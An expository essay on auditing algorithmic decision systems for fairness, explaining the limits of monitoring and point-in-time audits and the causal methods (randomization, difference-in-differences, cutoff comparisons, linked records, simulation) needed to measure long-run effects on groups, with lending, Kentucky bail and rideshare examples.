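The drift detector in the surgical study by Davis and colleagues monitored only the patient population as a whole, so results for one group could worsen without triggering an alarm. It would be sensible to monitor each group separately, audit after every known change to the model, and keep a fixed yearly audit in case the monitoring misses something. Galdón-Clavell likewise proposes continuous evaluation in addition to independent audits, partly because it gives later auditors a record of what happened between audits.

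### Cost, group data and delayed outcomes

The calculations cost little, and most of the expense is in collecting outcomes and investigating alarms. The 500 and 2,000 people in Ceross and Zhu's example must all have had the outcome in question. To compare true positive rates on that scale, the hypothetical lender would need about 1,250 applicants from B and 3,300 from A in every period, and would have to know which of them would repay.

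An outside auditor may also have to pay for each query to a model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) proposes testing one record at a time and stopping as soon as the evidence shows whether the disparity is within a tolerance. If the auditor can also see the model's scores, a gap in scores can be extra evidence, but it doesn't test exactly whether the final decisions are fair.

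Monitoring also needs a steady supply of group data. Ferrara notes that data-protection law may prevent a company from collecting data on sensitive traits, which rules out direct comparisons between groups. If the share of Barcelona's records that lack gender changed, the measured gap could change even if the agency treated everyone as before. Similarly, a lender could trigger an alarm by switching from self-reported to inferred race. Providers may also lack the data they need. Galdón-Clavell points out that EU law makes them responsible for monitoring after release, but much of the data on who applies and who gets shortlisted comes from the deployer's operations.

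Even very large datasets can have too few people in small groups to monitor disparities. Davis and colleagues could compare only Black and white patients by race, because splitting the data by quarter left too few patients in other groups. Native American and Alaska Native patients had 1,171 operations in 2013. At the overall death rate of 1.1 per cent, that would mean about three deaths a quarter, far too few to detect a change in a model's errors.

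A lender can monitor selection rates on the day it makes its decisions, but it has to wait for repayment outcomes to measure error rates. Suppose it takes two years to learn whether a borrower has repaid, and 1,000 people from B apply each year. If the model becomes worse at recognising good borrowers in B, the lender will have judged another 2,000 applicants from B before the first relevant outcomes arrive. It will never learn whether those it refused would have repaid. Cano and colleagues' description of the lending problem follows the usual assumption that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, which makes equal opportunity look easier to monitor than it is. A practical compromise is to monitor selection rates immediately and investigate any sudden change, since it may or may not mean that error rates have changed.

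### Who acts on an alarm, and what it means

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to respond. The deployer is usually best placed to do so, because it has the data and can stop using the system, but it also has a financial reason to set a high threshold or explain alarms away. An outside body could run the monitor instead, if the deployer supplied the data.

It is also unclear how to respond when monitoring detects a change in fairness. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks whether and when such a change justifies pausing a clinical tool. Pausing it can harm patients whom it was helping, and if the alarm was false, nothing offsets that harm. Davis and colleagues want hospitals to set fairness expectations for each model and decide in advance how to trade overall accuracy against accuracy for particular groups. This would at least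 prevent a hospital from choosing its standard after seeing the result.

Cano and colleagues describe automatic "enforcers" that override some decisions to keep a measure within a target range. For example, an enforcer could give each group its own cut-off. The methods they describe for minimizing these overrides assume that the probability of each decision is known and constant, which is rarely true of a real lender. Separate cut-offs also carry legal risk, and an enforcer would hide the disparity without identifying its cause.

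Monitoring can show that a measured disparity has changed, but finding the cause takes a separate investigation. Suppose a lender's monitor shows the gap in approval rates widening from 12 to 16 percentage points, a change larger than the margin of error. The lender may have retrained its model, different people may have applied, or a new application form may have changed how people report their race. Rerunning the old model on the new applications would show how much the retraining contributed, but not why different people applied.

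Monitoring approval rates also can't show whether a change helped anyone. In the earlier example where the lender reached demographic parity, the monitor would have shown the approval gap closing to zero even as group B's average credit score fell.

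## What it takes to measure a long-run effect

The long-run effect depends on how decisions change people afterwards, and the audit data don't contain that information. The lender therefore couldn't have foreseen the fall in group B's average credit score by collecting more decisions or choosing a better fairness criterion.

### Why the audit data are not enough

A long-run effect is a difference between two histories. If W is a group's average credit score after some number of years, the effect of a model f on that group is

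E = W(with f) − W(without f)

Only one of these histories ever happens. The argument that a point-in-time audit can't reveal E has three premises:

1. The audit's result is a function of the model, f, and the population on the audit date, D_t.
2. E also depends on how decisions change people after that date.
3. Two worlds can have the same f and D_t but differ in how decisions change people.

The audit has the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same result. Since E can differ between them, no formula applied to the audit data can be right in both.

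For example, suppose the hypothetical lender replaces its original rule with demographic parity, so "without f" means keeping the original rule. A repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points in both worlds, but a default lowers it by 150 points in one and 25 in the other.

| Group B | Default costs 150 points | Default costs 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio under parity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
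| True positive rate under parity | 92% | 92% |
| False positive rate under parity | 32% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value under parity | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Change in mean score, original rule | +6.0 | +21.0 |
| Change in mean score, parity | −1.2 | +22.8 |
| Effect of adopting parity | −7.2 | +1.8 |

The auditor has identical records in both worlds and reports a perfect impact ratio in each, yet the new rule harms group B in one world and helps it in the other. The records can be identical if the credit bureau sets the penalty for this kind of loan the day after the audit, because past defaults then won't have lowered people's scores more in the harsher world.

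Parity adds 120 borrowers from B, of whom 48 repay and 72 default. If a default lowers a borrower's score by d points, the effect on B's mean score is (48 × 75 − 72d) / 1,000, or 3.6 − 0.072d. Parity raises that mean only if d is below 50.

Statisticians say that a quantity like this is not identifiable from the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) addresses a similar problem with counterfactual criteria by calculating a range of possible values instead of a single one. An auditor who knew only that d lies between 25 and 150 could report that the effect is between −7.2 and +1.8 points, which leaves open whether the rule does any good.

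### Why following up borrowers is not enough either

The lender could wait five years and look up everyone's credit score. Suppose it had approved all applicants with scores of 650 or more and refused the rest, and that the approved applicants gained 20 points on average while the refused applicants gained 10. The loans may have added 10 points, or they may have done nothing and people with higher scores would have gained 10 points more anyway. Both explanations fit the records, because the lender never approved anyone with a score below 650 or refused anyone with a score of 650 or more.

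Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. They want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same features, the records contain only one ŷ for each x. M is then not identifiable without further assumptions, however many people the lender follows.

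The researchers also ran simulations based on US census data, in which a new forecasting model took the old model's predictions as an extra input. If those predictions depended entirely on people's features, the extra input made the forecasts worse when a different model was in use. Adding some randomness to the old predictions was enough to prevent this.

Their proof covers predictions that change people's outcomes but not who applies. If refusals also discourage people from applying, the problem gets harder.

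### Would repeated audits reveal the trend?

An auditor could repeat the audit every year and record each group's average score, but would still see only what happened under the rule the lender used. Suppose a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points, and rising wages add 3 points to everyone's score in the year the lender adopts parity. B's mean score rises by 1.8 points, which looks like progress, but it would have risen by 9 under the original rule.

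The records of Barcelona's employment agency show that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank over five years, but not whether the agency's process contributed. Galdón-Clavell concludes from this variation that periodic assessment alone can't establish fairness. That is right about how the agency treats men and women, but even continuous assessment would not show why the gap shrank.

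An effect that builds up over years shows only in repeated measurements, so a good design needs repeated audits. It also needs a comparison that shows what would have happened without the system. If some branches or cities adopt the system later than others, they can provide that comparison until they adopt it.

### Are audits only meant to check treatment?

A defender of audits could reply that they were never meant to measure welfare. A lender wrongs a woman if it refuses her a loan because of her sex, whatever happens to her credit score afterwards. Discrimination law also mostly concerns the decision itself. This seems right, and it is a good reason to keep doing audits, but a defender who makes this reply concedes that audits don't measure long-run effects.

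A company is also mistaken if it cites a good audit as evidence that its system benefits a group. People are likely to make this mistake, since Liu and colleagues describe it as conventional wisdom that fairness criteria promote the long-term well-being of the groups they protect. Treatment and welfare are also hard to separate over time. A borrower whose credit score falls by 150 points this year will probably be refused a loan next year, and the next audit will count that refusal as treatment.

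### What if the effects are already known?

If the lender knows that a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 150 points, a repayment raises it by 75 and a refusal leaves it unchanged, it can calculate the effect of parity from a single audit. This objection is logically sound, but those numbers have to come from outside the audit, and ordinary lending data rarely supply them. Palit and colleagues point out that credit datasets usually record applicants once, under a single acceptance rule, so they don't show what happens to the same people over time or when the rule changes.

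They also describe a harder case, in which repeated refusals lead a group to stop applying. Two policies that treat the remaining applicants in the same way would then produce identical records, even if they had different effects on the people who left.

Old records can mislead even about people who keep applying. In the earlier example of interest rates, each percentage point of predicted risk raised the real default rate by half a point. Suppose the lender estimates default rates from records made under its old model, then switches to a model whose predictions are 10 points higher. The default rate will rise by 5 points, and a forecast based on the old records will miss the whole increase. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this kind of error grows with the strength of the effect and the distance between the two models' predictions.

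The estimate doesn't have to be exact, though. To decide whether parity helps group B, the lender only needs to know whether a default subtracts more or less than 50 points. M describes how people respond to a prediction, so it doesn't depend on which model made the prediction. A good measurement could therefore stay useful after a provider withdraws the model, which matters because a five-year study will usually outlast the software it began with.

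### Random assignment

The most direct way to measure a loan's effect is to assign loans at random. Of the 120 applicants in B whom parity would add, the lender could approve a random 60, refuse the other 60 and compare the two groups' average scores a few years later. On average, the two groups would differ only in whether they got a loan.

If a default lowers a score by 150 points, a loan lowers these applicants' scores by 60 points on average, but if a default lowers a score by 25, a loan raises them by 15. If people's scores also change for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 100 points, the comparison has a standard error of about 18 points. The trial then has roughly a 90 per cent chance of detecting the 60-point drop but only about a one in eight chance of detecting the 15-point rise. The lender would need about 700 people in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting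 the rise. Detecting a difference of the same size between the effects of loans on A and B takes about four times as many people in total.

The design assumes that the lender can trace both halves equally well, and that one person's loan doesn't affect anyone else. The second assumption often holds in a small trial but fails when a whole market changes. If every bank adopted parity, house prices or interest rates might change too, and a trial with 60 loans can't measure that.

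Trials also face legal and ethical obstacles. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random. Palit and colleagues argue that measuring long-term harm to a protected group is indefensible because it means using rules one expects to fail. This is too sweeping, because the case for a trial is reasonably strong if the lender doesn't know whether a loan would help these applicants and the trial adds approvals instead of taking them away. But about 36 of the 60 new borrowers would default, so the lender should at least tell applicants about the trial and set a point at which it would stop. A trial held only in group B would also treat applicants differently because of their group, which could be illegal.

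Some institutions already assign people to decision-makers almost at random. New York City courts assign defendants to bail judges this way, and some judges release far more people than others. The more lenient judges' cases therefore provide evidence of how defendants behave after release when stricter judges would have jailed them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this evidence to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct for each race. They found that the disparate impact of judges' decisions accounted for two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants. The same method could measure effects on later jobs or arrests, as long as the choice of judge affects those outcomes only through the bail decision.

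### When discrimination moves to a later stage

Random assignment can also show how people adapt to a change meant to remove bias. After studies found racial bias on ride-hailing apps, several platforms stopped showing drivers the rider's race and gender with each request. But drivers still saw the rider's picture after accepting, and could then cancel.

In *When Transparency Fails* (2021), Jorge Mejia and Chris Parker tested the result. They requested rides on a major platform in Washington, DC, between early October and mid-November 2018, randomly varying the riders' names and profile pictures. Blavity reported a total of 3,200 connections with drivers.

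The researchers found no remaining bias at the request stage, but after accepting, drivers cancelled on about 8 per cent of minority riders and 3 per cent of white riders, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Racial Bias in Rideshare Platforms*. If about half of the connections involved minority riders, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. Drivers also cancelled more often on riders whose pictures had a rainbow filter, a sign of support for gay and transgender rights, but they did not cancel more often on women.

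An auditor who checked only requests would have passed the platform. Riders may even have been worse off in one respect, because a rider whose driver cancels has already spent time waiting and must start again, as Mejia and Parker explain in a post for LSE Business Review. They suggest either hiding riders' characteristics until the driver and rider are about to meet or showing those characteristics from the start.

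Drivers also cancelled on minority riders less often at peak times, when they earn more per ride, so an audit during rush hour would have understated the problem.

The experiment is strong evidence of bias in cancellations in late 2018. It is weaker evidence that hiding the information caused that bias, because Mejia and Parker didn't run the same test before the change. Some drivers may already have been cancelling on minority riders. To measure the effect of the change, the platform would have had to introduce it in some cities before others.

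### Phased introduction and Kentucky's bail law

Companies often introduce software one branch at a time anyway. Suppose the lender adopts parity in half of its branches and keeps the original rule in the rest. In the year when wages rise, B's mean score goes up by 1.8 points in the parity branches and 9 points in the others. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −7.2 points, the true effect. This method is called difference-in-differences.

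This comparison assumes that the two sets of branches would have followed the same trend without the change. The lender can make this more plausible by randomizing the order in which branches switch and checking that their trends matched beforehand. The method costs little, but the comparison ends when the last branch switches. If the lender takes two years to introduce the rule everywhere, it can't use this method to measure a five-year effect on new applicants.

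A law can create a similar comparison by changing the rules for only some people. Kentucky has used algorithms since 1976 to assess defendants' risk before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed. By 2011 the state's scores ran from 0 to 24, and judges could see whether a defendant counted as low, moderate or high risk. That June, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail, a payment for release from jail, from low- or moderate-risk defendants, but it made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants.

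In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared the groups before and after the law. Decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a baseline of 31 per cent, with no similar rise for the high-risk group. The groups' trends matched before the law, but Albright could compare only a few months of that period because the state had changed how it calculated the scores in March 2011.

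Albright's data end in 2013, and the effect didn't last. An earlier study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, The Intercept (2020) reports. Stevenson attributed this to judges "going back to their prior ways". An evaluation in the first year would have measured that year's effect correctly but predicted the fifth year's poorly.

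Judges also often departed from the software's recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance would have raised releases of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points. The Intercept describes a 2019 finding that judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black. An auditor who tested only the scores would have missed both the fading effect and this disparity, because both came from the judges' decisions.

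### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Many systems use a fixed cutoff, and people just above it usually resemble those just below. If a lender approves everyone who scores 650 or higher, it can compare later outcomes for applicants who scored 650 with those for applicants who scored 649. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, requires no experiment and harms nobody further because it uses decisions the lender has already made. But it needs many people near the cutoff, and nothing else that affects the outcomes can change at that score.

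That last assumption failed in Kentucky. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those who scored 14. It would have been wrong to treat this gap as the effect of the recommendation, because at the same cutoff the label changed from "moderate" to "high" and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rose from about 40 to 60 per cent.

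Albright could correct for this because the same jump appeared in data from before the law. The table shows how many percentage points more often defendants just below each cutoff avoided money bail.

| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate risk | about 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

About half of the 12.7 points were therefore unrelated to the recommendation. The remaining 6.2 may overstate its effect, because the law also made judges consider the risk labels, which some had previously ignored. Albright used the lower cutoff to estimate how many. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that cutoff, so the increase there must come from judges who had started using the labels. Since 2.0 is about 20 per cent of 9.9, judges had probably been using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases before the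 law.

Let R be the effect of the recommendation, L the effect of the label and F the effect of the difference in felony records. At the upper cutoff, R + L + F = 12.7 after the law and 0.8L + F = 6.5 before it. Subtracting gives R + 0.2L = 6.2. If F isn't negative, L can be at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1, so R lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Of defendants who scored 14, 16 per cent avoided money bail, so R is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

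These figures are imprecise. The 2.0-point difference isn't statistically significant, and the estimates from before the law are noisy. For defendants who scored 13, the comparison with the whole high-risk group gave an increase of 10.1 points instead of 6.2. Both methods suggest that the recommendation changed judges' decisions, but their estimates of the size of the change differ.

A cutoff also gives the effect only for people close to it. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) compares students who just passed or just failed a course at their first attempt, with a pass mark of 4.0. Those who narrowly failed were less likely to drop out over the next 12 and 24 months. The result doesn't show that failing badly would help anyone stay at university. Results like this depend on teachers not rounding up the marks of particular students, since students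 just above the pass mark would then differ from those just below it.

The lender has the same difficulty. A comparison at its cutoff would be a reasonable guide to the effects of approving the eight extra applicants it needs to satisfy the four-fifths rule. It would be a poor guide to the effects of approving all 120 needed for parity, because many of them are much riskier. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model in small steps and measuring the results along the way. This takes longer, but the lender would probably notice the harm before it had made all 120 loans.

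They also show that existing records can be enough without a cutoff or a lottery if the model is more complicated than the natural link between people's features and their outcomes. Suppose that, apart from the lender's influence, later scores rise in a straight line with income, while the lender's predictions follow a curve. Any matching curve in the later scores must then come from the predictions. This method requires the lender to know that the natural link is a straight line, which the records can't confirm.

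### Linking decisions to later records

Every design so far also requires data on what happened to people later, but much of the Kentucky evidence covers only judges' decisions. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, measured defendants' outcomes under a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for minor offences. The programme cut the total time people spent in jail by 43 per cent. The share who missed a court date rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Release rates alone would not have shown these outcomes. But they all occur before trial, so they don't show whether people kept their jobs or stayed out of trouble years later.

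A lender could match all its applicants, including those it refused, to later credit files or tax records. It would also have to save each prediction and decision at the time, along with the model version. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that their methods work only if someone recorded the predictions during data collection, and *Performative Prediction* repeats the point. If the provider has since changed the model, nobody can recover this information.

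Linked records also have gaps. Suppose the lender can trace only 70 of every 100 people it refused, and the average score of those 70 hasn't changed. If the other 30 dropped out of the credit system after losing the equivalent of 50 points each, the true average is a loss of 15 points, but the refusals look harmless. The lender should report how many people it couldn't trace in each group and calculate a range, as Gerchick and colleagues did for applicants of unknown race.

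The main ethical concern is privacy, because the study requires someone to keep names, decisions and protected traits for years. The EU's deletion rules may not allow this. A statistics office or university could hold the records instead and release only totals, if the law allowed the transfer. Linked records would show the lender what happened to everyone, but to learn why, it would also need a comparison from a lottery, a phased introduction or a cutoff.

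### Simulation with measured parameters

When a trial would be too slow or too harmful, a simulation can combine what other studies have measured. It calculates what would happen with the system and without it, which can't both be observed in reality. Its accuracy depends on the rules the researcher sets for how people respond.

One useful approach is to vary the uncertain figures and see which of them change the answer, as She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, do for both design choices and outside conditions. For the lender, let r be the number of points by which a refusal lowers someone's score. Parity spares 120 people in B a refusal, so its effect on B's mean score becomes

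3.6 − 0.072d + 0.12r

Suppose earlier studies put d between 40 and 80 points and r between 0 and 20. The effect of parity then lies between −2.2 and +3.1 points, so the lender still can't tell whether the rule helps. Uncertainty about defaults accounts for 2.9 points of this range and uncertainty about refusals for 2.4, so both are worth studying further. Following borrowers' credit files would help measure d. Measuring r is harder because it requires comparing refused applicants with similar people who got loans.

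A simulation costs little to run and exposes nobody to a bad rule, but it can't show a response that its designer left out. A simulation of Kentucky's bail law in which judges always followed the recommendation would have predicted a large and lasting rise in releases. To predict what happened, the researcher would have needed to know in advance that many judges would ignore the recommendation and that others would gradually return to their old habits.
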